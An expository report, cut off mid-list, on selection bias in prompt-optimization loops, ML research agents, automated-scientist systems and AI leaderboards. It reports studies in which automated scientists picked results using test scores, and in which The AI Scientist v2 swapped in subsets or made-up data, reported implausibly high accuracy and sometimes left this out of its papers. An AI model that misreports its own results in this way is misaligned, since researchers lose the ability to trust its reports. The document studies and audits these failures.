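In a self-improvement loop, each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next, so an error in one decision affects later ones. SIREN, the reporting procedure described earlier, corrects what a search reports at the end. Hu and Tang studied the decisions inside the loop. In most of their experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instruction for a task. Each round, or generation, had four steps.

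1. The model received its current instruction, the incumbent, together with four questions that it had answered wrongly.
2. It wrote four new versions.
3. The software scored each version on the same selection set as the incumbent.
4. If the best version scored higher than the incumbent, it became the new incumbent.

The last step is *greedy acceptance*, the rule that most such systems use.

Hu and Tang model the measured gain of each version as

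measured gain = true gain + shared error + individual error.

The shared error arises because the loop compares all four versions with the same incumbent. If the incumbent was unlucky on the selection set, all four look better than they are. On a new selection set this error is zero on average, so the gain of the best-scoring version is overstated by

(1 − r) × S × expected maximum.

Here S is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a generation, and r is their reliability. The expected maximum of four standard normal draws is 1.03.

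This formula describes the best-scoring version in every generation, including generations where the loop keeps its incumbent. Accepted changes are overstated by more, because favourable errors make a change more likely to be accepted. Suppose rewrites lower accuracy by seven points on average, and the true effects, the shared error and the individual errors each have a standard deviation of five points. The best-scoring of four rewrites then looks 3.6 points better than it is, on average, and greedy acceptance keeps it about half the time. The accepted rewrites have an average measured gain of 5.8 points but an average true loss of 2.0, so their gain is overstated by 7.8 points.

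Hu and Tang compared the model's predictions with 72 changes that loops accepted in their first generation. They used separate pilot runs to estimate how much rewrites typically help or harm.

| Selection items | Actual overstatement | Predicted for accepted changes | Predicted if acceptance is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points | 2.2 points |
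| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |

The averages agree well, but predictions for a single task could be several points off. With 16 items, a small model's gains on sorting bank customers' queries were overstated by 12.9 points, compared with a predicted 7.0. On question classification, the overstatement was 1.9 points, compared with a predicted 5.9. Each of these comparisons rests on only four to six accepted changes.

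### Results over whole runs

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study of 336 runs, and wrote down their hypotheses and tests before starting. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and three tasks: TREC (classifying questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank queries into 77 types) and GSM8K (school math problems). Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." They measured true performance on 600 held-out items.

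In earlier exploratory runs, the failed questions shown to the model came from the selection set, so a larger set also gave the model more varied examples. In the main study, these questions came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table shows results for greedy acceptance, each averaged over eight runs.

| Model and task | Final inflation, 16 items | Final inflation, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
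|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, where it fell just short of significance.

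TREC was the only task where the larger set clearly improved the instructions themselves. More accurate scoring cannot help when none of the rewrites are good. In a separate Banking77 run that scored every rewrite on held-out items, none of the small model's first rewrites helped, and only 4% of the later ones did. The 16-item loops on Banking77 still raised their selection scores by 12.5 points.

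On TREC, much of the gain came from the first rewrite, because the one-sentence instruction was so easy to improve. With a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the first generation produced nearly all of the final gain on TREC and Banking77. Hu and Tang therefore restarted that model's loop from a competent instruction, which is closer to refining a prompt that already works, as a developer would. With 16 items, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the results of the first half, so they treat the combined comparison as exploratory.

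### Why a lucky incumbent is hard to replace

A loop that reuses its selection set also keeps any lucky score its current best instruction received. Suppose an instruction with a true accuracy of 70% gets 13 of 16 items right, a score of 81%. A new version with a true accuracy of 75% must get at least 14 right to replace it. If the two versions' results are independent, this happens only about 20% of the time.

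Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism *lock-in*. It could make greedy acceptance stricter than it looks, because a new version has to beat the incumbent's luck as well as its ability. The results fit this explanation. In 16-item loops, changes accepted against an incumbent that had won on the same items were overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 under the model for new items. The incumbent's score still became more inflated over a run, from 7.6 points in the first three generations to 13.6 in the last ten.

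Drawing new selection items every generation would remove the incumbent's advantage, but it might make the loop worse. If most rewrites are harmful, each new set of items gives a harmful rewrite another chance to win by luck. In the extreme case where all rewrites are equally harmful, performance falls steadily while every accepted change appears to be an improvement.

Hu and Tang tried new items in one small experiment on TREC, with 64 items per generation and three runs of each kind. The loops with new items accepted 33 changes and gained 14.4 points, while those that reused their items accepted 16 and gained 21.3. The loops with new items happened to produce fewer usable rewrites, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of lock-in.

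It is also unclear whether lock-in makes loops miss real improvements. In runs with 256 selection items, 1.7% of the versions written in generations 11 to 20 beat the incumbent on the selection set, but 16% beat it on held-out items. Most of that 16% were ahead by less than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out comparison, so many may not have been better.

### What two prompt optimizers reported

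Hu and Tang also measured two existing prompt optimizers, with Qwen3.5-4B answering the questions and a larger model writing the prompts. In the GEPA runs described at the start of the report, the measured gain on TREC was 38.8 points on the 16 selection items, but the true gain was 19.2. Of the 19.6-point difference, 14.1 points came from the returned prompt's inflated score. The other 5.5 came from the starting prompt, which by chance scored below its true accuracy on those items and so made the gain look larger.

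With 256 selection items, GEPA's reported gain on TREC was 15.9 points, and its real gain was 18.9. The real gain was almost the same as with 16 items because both versions had a budget of 1,000 scored answers. Scoring each prompt on 256 items used up that budget quickly, so GEPA found only three candidates. To test whether the larger set would do better than the smaller one with a bigger budget, Hu and Tang extended it to 2,250 scored answers. They also started GEPA from a strong prompt, with a budget of 2,000 to 2,750.

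The other optimizer, MIPROv2, first writes a list of instructions and then searches among them. In this study, it had 16 new instructions to choose from, and the list was nearly the same for both sizes of selection set, so the comparison shows how well it chose. The table gives average gains in points over five runs.

| Optimizer and task | 16 items, reported | 16 items, real | 256 items, reported | 256 items, real |
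|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong prompt, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong prompt, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

In the longer runs, GEPA collected 91 candidates with 16 items and nine with 256. The wider search seems to have made up for the noisier scores, since GEPA's real gains were not detectably larger with 256 items. MIPROv2 had no such advantage from the small set, and on TREC its real gain nearly doubled with 256 items. With 16 items, up to nine of MIPROv2's candidates tied for the best score, and it kept the first of them, which was the starting prompt in three of ten runs.

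A developer with a limited budget might therefore reasonably use a small selection set to search more widely, but could not rely on the scores to tell whether the search had worked. When GEPA started from a strong prompt, its internal scores showed a gain of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were below five. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

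Greedy acceptance keeps any new version that scores higher, so an obvious remedy is to require more evidence. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a rule based on betting. The rule compares the new and current versions item by item and ignores items that both get right or both get wrong.

1. The rule starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. On each remaining item, it bets half of its current stake that the new version is the one that got the item right. The stake grows by half if this is true and falls by half if it is false.
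3. If the stake reaches 20, the loop accepts the change. If the items run out first, the loop rejects it.

If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds even with a check after every item, so the test can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

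ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts, with 40 items for selection and 120 separate items for checking the results. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was known to bring a large improvement. Greedy acceptance made three or more changes per run on average, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on the separate items. PACE removed the harmful instruction in every run, accepted no other changes, and needed about 18% fewer scored items. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose 57 points under both rules. For the 3-billion model, it rose 54 points on average under greedy acceptance, with large differences between runs, and a consistent 74 points under PACE.

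In a second experiment, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted less than one change per run and kept accuracy close to its starting level.

The setup of these experiments favours cautious rules, because the improvement in the first was large enough for almost any test to detect, and rejecting everything in the second would have lost little. In both, a conventional test on a fixed number of items did about as well as PACE. When ZayxShawn made the planted instruction less harmful, so that removing it was worth 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18.

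PACE's 5% limit also applies to one candidate at a time, so a loop that tests 200 useless changes could accept up to ten of them on average. The limit assumes that the loop did not use earlier scores on the same items to shape the candidate or pick it as the best of several. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a rule that gives each new change a smaller share of a total error budget to limit the risk over the whole run. Its individual parts have statistical guarantees, but the paper does not prove that the combination is safe when the system under test also proposes the changes.

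#### Single decisions and whole runs

Hu and Tang compared PACE and several other rules with greedy acceptance. The standard *McNemar's test*, like PACE, counts only the items on which the two versions differ. *Select-then-confirm* chooses the best version on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The *Bayes gate* uses pilot runs to estimate how often rewrites help, then accepts a change only if its estimated true gain is positive.

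The Bayes gate can require a large measured gain. If the errors of different candidates are independent, it accepts a gain above

−μ × e² / s²,

where μ is the average true effect of a rewrite, s is the standard deviation of those effects and e is the standard error of a measured gain. If rewrites lower accuracy by seven points on average, s is five points and e is seven, the measured gain must exceed about 14 points. Greedy acceptance is the best rule only if rewrites are neutral on average.

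The researchers first tested the rules on single decisions, each with newly drawn selection items. The table shows the average change in true accuracy per decision.

| Rule | 16 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | −0.47 points | +0.50 points |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| McNemar's test at the 5% level | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | +0.55 |
| Bayes gate | +0.28 | +0.66 |
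| Perfect choice | +1.40 | +1.61 |

With 16 items, greedy acceptance did harm on average and the Bayes gate did best, mainly because it accepted only 8% of changes, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. More than half of the changes the Bayes gate accepted were still harmful. PACE almost never accepted a change, because the new version has to win at least eight more items than it loses, which rarely happens on a 16-item test.

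The advantage disappeared over whole runs that reused their 16 items. Loops with the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy loops on average, and those with select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the study was too small to reliably detect an improvement of less than about three points. McNemar's test did much worse on TREC, losing 7.4 points of real gain with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. It accepted only three changes over 32 runs, compared with 69 for greedy acceptance.

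Hu and Tang did not test PACE as published over whole runs, but in exploratory runs they used a related rule that adjusts the size of its bets. With 16 items, this rule accepted no changes in the settings they tried. With 64 items on TREC, its gain was close to that of greedy acceptance for the small model, but for the larger model it gained 5.9 points compared with 15.4 for greedy acceptance, with only three runs each.

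The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When there is nothing to gain, as in ZayxShawn's second experiment, a rule that rejects almost everything is close to ideal. On TREC, moderate gains were possible over several rewrites, and strict rules missed many of them. Lock-in may also have protected the greedy loops from some of the harm seen in single decisions. A cautious rule therefore makes most sense for a system that already works well, where real improvements are rare and bad changes do a lot of harm.

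### Checking the result with 64 new items

Since no rule that Hu and Tang tested made a loop's own scores trustworthy, they recommend reporting a held-out result with its standard error. They also tested how small the held-out set could be. Their *audit set* contains items the loop never uses for selection. The developer scores only the starting instruction and the incumbent near the end of the run, so a 64-item audit takes 128 evaluations. A 20-generation loop with four candidates per generation and 16 selection items takes 1,280 evaluations, so the audit adds 10% more.

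The table compares ways to estimate the real gain from such loops. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and random variation.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| The loop's own scores after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
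| Audit with 64 items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage, which reduces each accepted gain according to its reliability, removed most of the average bias without using extra resources. But it corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other two tasks. Shrinkage relies on differences among the candidates in a generation, so it cannot detect errors they all share, including the amount by which past luck has inflated the incumbent's score.

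The 64-item audit removed the average bias, but its typical error of 5.7 points was almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points. An audit of this size can show that a reported gain of 25 points is mostly luck, but it cannot reliably distinguish a gain of three points from none. Hu and Tang estimate that making that distinction would take a few hundred items. For loops with 256 selection items, the audit was still unbiased, but its typical error was 6.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the loop's own scores. A developer with a large selection set therefore needs a larger audit set too.

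## AI research agents that choose among their own results

An AI research agent works like a prompt optimizer, but its candidates are whole programs. It writes many programs that each train a machine learning model, scores them on labeled data, and submits the one that scores highest.

MLE-bench, a widely used test of such agents, consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. The agent gets a competition's description and training data, and it usually has 24 hours to produce predictions for a test set whose labels it never sees. It earns a medal if its score would have won one on the original leaderboard.

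Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, describe one well-known agent, AIDE, roughly as follows.

1. A language model drafts several programs. Each one trains a model and reports a validation score, usually from five-part cross-validation.
2. The agent takes the program with the highest validation score and has the language model make one change to it.
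3. If the new program crashes, the language model reads the error message and tries to repair it.
4. The agent repeats steps 2 and 3 until time runs out, then submits the program with the highest validation score.

Luck in the validation scores can therefore affect both which program the agent builds on and which one it submits.

### Choosing by validation score or by test score

The program with the best validation score may not have the best test score. Toledo and colleagues measured how much this lowers the agents' medal rate. For the programs that each agent had written, they compared choosing the submission by validation score, as the agent does, with choosing it by test score, which a real competitor would not know. The gap is the medal rate when choosing by test score minus the medal rate when choosing by validation score.

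On 22 of the easier competitions, the gap was 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent, which is large for agents that won medals in only 40% to 47% of attempts. Letting the agents use test scores throughout the search raised medal rates by 9.4 and 12.4 points for two agents that explore several lines of work, and by 15 and 16.6 points for two that always build on the current best candidate. For the first two agents, changing only the final choice recovered the whole loss.

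AIDE's validation scores kept improving over the 24 hours, but its actual medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues call this systematic overfitting.

The gap resembles regret, but it overstates how many medals a better selection method could win. The program with the highest test score was probably lucky on the test set, so picking it is another case of the winner's curse. The paper suggests submitting the top three programs by validation score and counting the best result. This raised medal rates by about 10 points, but it is affected by the same problem.

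In a close competition, luck alone could produce a gain of that size. If three equally good programs each have a 40% chance of a medal, and their test-set errors have a correlation of 0.9, the chance that at least one wins a medal is about 51%. Many competitions are not that close, so luck probably explains only part of the gap.

The study also does not establish why the validation scores were misleading. Each program calculated its own score, so a poor program could get the top score through a favourable split of the data, a bug in its scoring code or repeated tuning on the same items.

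### Scoring programs outside the agent

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by many of the same researchers at Meta. They suspected that the scoring was at fault. Programs that split the data at random can get lucky splits, and the agent's software sometimes misreads a score from a program's output. The researchers also saw bugs that gave a program a perfect validation score regardless of the data. An agent that relies on such a score will keep building on a broken program.

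Bugs like this have the same effect as the rare huge errors in best-of-n sampling, so a longer search makes them riskier. If one program in 200 had such a bug, a search of 100 programs would include at least one buggy program 39% of the time, and a search of 500 would include at least one 92% of the time.

AIRA2, their new agent, scores programs differently.

1. Before the search, the software splits the labeled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for scoring during the search and 10% for the final choice. Every program and every run uses the same split.
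2. The agent sees only the training labels. A separate controller runs each finished program, scores it on the search set and returns only the score.
3. After the search, the controller chooses the submission by its score on the last 10%, which played no part in the search.

The researchers ran AIRA2 three times on each of 30 competitions, with and without this protocol. They measured the agent's average position on the original leaderboard, from 0 for last place to 100 for first.

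| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AIRA2 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Programs report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| New protocol, but every program written from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

In the paper's table, the protocol adds 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours, though the text gives 13.0 and 18.4. The standard errors are about four points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The medal rate at 24 hours was 57.8% with the protocol and 46.5% without it. AIRA2 achieved these results even though it trained on only 80% of the labeled data.

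With the protocol, performance kept rising for 72 hours. Choosing the submission by its score on the search set worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on the untouched final set. If the agent had been fitting its programs to the search items, the search scores should have become a worse guide over time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation rather than memorized data. They add that real overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power.

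The evidence supports this conclusion for searches of this length, and it agrees with Bertran and colleagues' finding that agents working from a hidden selection set barely overfitted it. But noise also causes the winner's curse, so the study counts against gradual fitting to the validation items as an explanation for the earlier results and supports the selection of lucky scores. The study also concerns the quality of the chosen program, whose score on the search set could still be too high.

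The experiment removed the whole protocol at once, so it doesn't show which part mattered most. The separate final set seems to have added little. Scoring every program on the same items should help, because luck that affects them all equally doesn't change their ranking, but Schneider and colleagues found that fixed splits had small and mixed effects in ordinary tuning. Much of AIRA2's improvement may therefore have come from the outside controller, which prevents a program's own bugs from inflating its score.

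Newer agents win far more medals than the ones Toledo and colleagues studied, so the gap of 9 to 13 points may not apply to them. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei, reports medals in 80.3% of attempts on the 22 easier competitions and 70.2% on all 75. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 76.0% on all 75 in a single run with 48 hours per competition. ScienceFlow's agent still picks the version with the best validation score. The researchers traced one of its runs, in a competition to tell icebergs from ships in satellite images. Its validation loss fell from 0.110 to 0.060, and its test results improved too. This evidence comes from only one competition, where the agent won a medal in all three runs.

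A medal rate cannot show whether an agent's own scores are trustworthy. Bespoke Labs has built AutoResearchExam, a benchmark of 29 research tasks, to test this. Agents work for 24 hours to improve a validation score, but the benchmark grades them by how quickly their score on a separate, hidden test rises.

### Systems that write the whole paper

Some systems, called automated scientists, also plan the experiments and write a paper about the results. MLE-bench hides the test labels from the agent, but an automated scientist often runs its own tests, so it can see the test scores before deciding which result to report.

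In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, classifying sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each system scores its experiments internally and picks the most promising one, and the researchers checked whether test scores influenced that choice.

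Researchers took 20 research projects and selected five experiments from each whose training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. They then made a second version in which they reversed only the test scores, so the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. Each system chose ten times per project in each version, for 200 trials with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same experiments in both versions.

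| Validation rank of the chosen experiment | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores. Almost half the time, The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst validation score, which now had the best test score.

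The experiment does not show how much this inflates published results, because validation and test scores rarely disagree so completely and the inflation depends on the size of the test set. Choosing the best of five equally good methods would inflate the score by only about half a point on the 10,000 test items used here, but by about four points on 200 items.

Luo and colleagues also found a fault with larger effects. In a separate experiment, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that no legitimate method could score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with made-up data, rather than training on the test data, and the resulting papers sometimes did not mention the replacement.

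#### What an auditor can detect

Readers of the finished paper cannot see the experiments the system left out. To test how much this matters, Luo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit research projects for four problems: unsuitable benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and selective reporting. They used 200 examples for each problem, half of which had the problem.

The auditor was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For selective reporting alone, its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%.

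Logs and code contain useful evidence, but this auditor is not accurate enough to rely on. With full access, it caught 67% of the projects with selective reporting and wrongly flagged 27% of the others. If one project in ten had the problem, only about one in five flagged projects would actually have it. The researchers created some of the faulty examples by hand and did not test human auditors or stronger models.

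### Audits of agents that improve themselves

An agent can also rewrite its own *harness*, the code and instructions that connect a language model to its tools, memory and task. The candidates are then versions of the agent, and scoring each one means running it on a set of tasks. This takes a lot of computation, so the scores are often based on few tasks and few runs.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, criticise earlier studies for reporting final results on the same tasks that guided the rewriting, and for not checking whether simply trying each task several times would have worked as well. They addressed both problems in their own tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands. They used three language models and allowed every method five rounds or attempts.

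| Method, when the agent can check its work with the task's own tests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 67.6% |
| Rewritten harness, one attempt | 69.7% |
| Any success during the five rounds of rewriting | 79.0% |
| Any success in five separate attempts, original harness | 82.0% |
| Any success in five attempts that each revise the last | 87.1% |

Most of the apparent benefit of rewriting the harness came from having several attempts. Wang and colleagues then used 45 tasks to rewrite the harness, 10 to choose the best version and 34 to test it. The original and rewritten harnesses each solved an average of 63.2% of the test tasks.

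Their results don't fully support their interpretation of this as severe overfitting. The rewritten harness had gained only about two points on the tasks used to develop it, so there was little gain to lose. With 34 tasks, each is worth about three points, so a small real improvement could easily go unnoticed. The choice of version was also noisy because it depended on just 10 tasks.

The same researchers found large gains on long games when an agent could rewrite its harness while playing. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 visual games with unexplained rules, this agent scored 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 43.3 for a fixed harness given the same number of moves. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. The agent adapted to each game separately, so these results do not show that a harness improved on one game would help on another.

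*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of improvement that carries over. Its system, AIDE², proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent over eight days and accepted seven, which raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The grade came from private data, and each rewritten agent saw only public scores while it worked. But the system used this grade to choose among the rewrites, so the final figure may still be too high.

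The researchers therefore tested the final agent on four benchmarks that had not been used to select it. It did better than the original agent on all four, and it matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. An earlier version did better than the final one on two of the four, so a higher grade did not always mean a better agent.

One of the accepted changes was meant to stop the agent from choosing lucky results. It lowered each program's score according to how far that score was from the median of the top programs. Like shrinkage of equally precise scores, this left the ranking unchanged. When the researchers replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which program the agent chose.

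Srikanth and colleagues could not tell whether an improved agent is better at improving agents, because their results varied too much between runs. They compared an improved agent with the engineers' version in this role, using three runs of 50 steps each, and the average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782.

A loose rule for accepting changes can also add useless code to a harness. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) studies fixes for failures that never happened. Such a fix doesn't lower the score, so it passes a rule that accepts any change that is "not worse". Under that rule, 11 of 60 harnesses contained one after four rounds. When the rule required a strict improvement, the number stayed at two.

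#### Measuring a model that has not changed

A direct way to test a claim of self-improvement is to run the same evaluation on a model that had no chance to improve. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this for self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The study covered one 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on math problems. It did not involve agents, but the same check would apply to them.

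Some researchers count a problem as newly learned if the model never solved it in, say, 128 attempts before training but solves it at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. When Xu and colleagues evaluated the untrained model twice, it solved 7 of the 25 problems it had never solved in the first evaluation, so it appeared to have learned them. This happened because the 25 problems were selected for having no successes the first time, so they included some that the model could solve but had missed by chance. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing all of the first 128 attempts and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

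Requiring two successes removed all seven false discoveries, but across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, 5.8% of the unsolved problems still passed the stricter rule. The researchers instead combined 11 evaluations of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested each problem for a significant change. This method produced no false improvements when they held out each of the 11 evaluations in turn.

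They then applied it to 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Self-training improved performance on 0 to 2 of these problems per run, while training on a stronger model's answers improved performance on 8 to 11. On the 10 problems that the untrained model had never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

The comparison with an unchanged model can also confirm real effects. On a separate set of 1,163 problems, self-training made the model fail on 88 to 106 that it had solved before. Re-evaluating the unchanged model typically produced about eight such failures. In the run with 106 failures, average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points.

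## Leaderboards and claims about what AI systems can do

Selection can happen twice on a public leaderboard. A company may test many versions of a model and submit only the best one, and readers then focus mostly on whichever model ranks first. The error bars on the published scores don't account for either step.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert the votes into scores, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one AI model beats the other. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, and a 10-point lead about 51%.

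In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested several unreleased models on the site at once and published only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 such models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor whose models are also on the leaderboard.

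The researchers simulated a company that tests many variants with an average score of 1,200 and publishes the best. According to the paper's text, testing 20 variants raises the published score by about 50 points. The paper's summary of findings gives a much larger gain, about 100 points from ten variants. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, a 50-point gain from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a 100-point gain from ten requires about 65. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on how much the researchers assume the variants differ.

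LMArena's organizers objected to this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They wrote that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and they put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. They had simulated submissions of identical models, according to *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note on their analysis.

The formula for equally good candidates gives a similar figure. After 3,000 votes against well-matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 identical models' scores would be about 14 points too high. After 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires to list a model, it would be about 25 points too high.

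The organizers' 11 points are pure inflation, because identical models' scores differ only by luck. Part of the researchers' 50 points comes from choosing a better model, because the variants really did differ. The organizers consider this part harmless, since they think a benchmark should help companies find their best model. But a rival that submits only one variant doesn't get the same benefit, and the winning variant may be better at pleasing Arena's voters without being better at anything else. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the organizers criticised Meta in April 2025 for not making clear that its Llama 4 entry was customized for human preference.

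#### A live test with identical models

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the organizers that the copies were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

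The organizers replied that the difference between the identical copies is ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlap. This is true, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but a company that publishes only its better score benefits from that noise. With margins that wide, the better of two identical copies scores about six points too high on average. The 38-point gap between the larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, so part of it is probably real, although the paper describes these two scores as extremes.

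Private testing also gives companies more of the site's prompts, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The organizers answered that ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 items and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would have gained on Arena itself.

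#### New votes and current rules

Votes that arrive after a company has chosen its model are free of selection bias. If Arena keeps the earlier votes, an inflation of 11 points after 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 points after another 3,000, and to about one point after another 27,000. If Arena drops the earlier votes, the inflation disappears at once. Arena has dropped earlier votes at least once. In July 2026 it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from July 1 onwards, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which gives no reason.

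In their reply, the organizers promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would label the released model's score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes after release. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, apply a similar label, "preliminary", to the score of every model that a company tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has enough new votes, but the rules don't specify how many.

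Companies may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the variants they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result and to limit how many variants each company can test at a time, for example to three. Arena's organizers say the system is fair because any company can test as many variants as the site has room for. They also say that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that they had helped Cohere test nine such models in early 2025.

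Equal access would make the competition fairer, but it would not tell readers how many variants each company tried.

### Whether the leader is really the best model

Many leaderboards show a 95% confidence interval for each score. Such an interval contains the true score 95% of the time for a model picked in advance. It doesn't give the probability that the top-ranked model is the best, which also depends on all the other models.

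Suppose one model has a true accuracy of 80%, nine others have a true accuracy of 79%, and a benchmark tests all ten on 500 items. If the models' sampling errors are independent, the best model scores highest only about 21% of the time, even though each model's confidence interval contains its true accuracy 95% of the time.

Arena uses the separate intervals to calculate a "rank spread" for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals don't lie entirely below its own. This rule is cautious when comparing two models, because their intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between their scores is statistically significant. It is less cautious for a long list, because if 100 models were equally good, the highest and lowest scores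 would usually be far enough apart for the rule to rank one model above the other.

#### Confidence sets for first place

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, measures how often the reported winner is truly the best model. The rate was 0% to 58% on benchmark data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models on several fixed tests.

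Instead of a single winner, the paper proposes reporting a *confidence set*, a list of models that contains the truly best one with at least 95% probability. The method is called multiple comparisons with the best.

1. A program draws a new set of questions at random from the existing ones and rescores every model on it.
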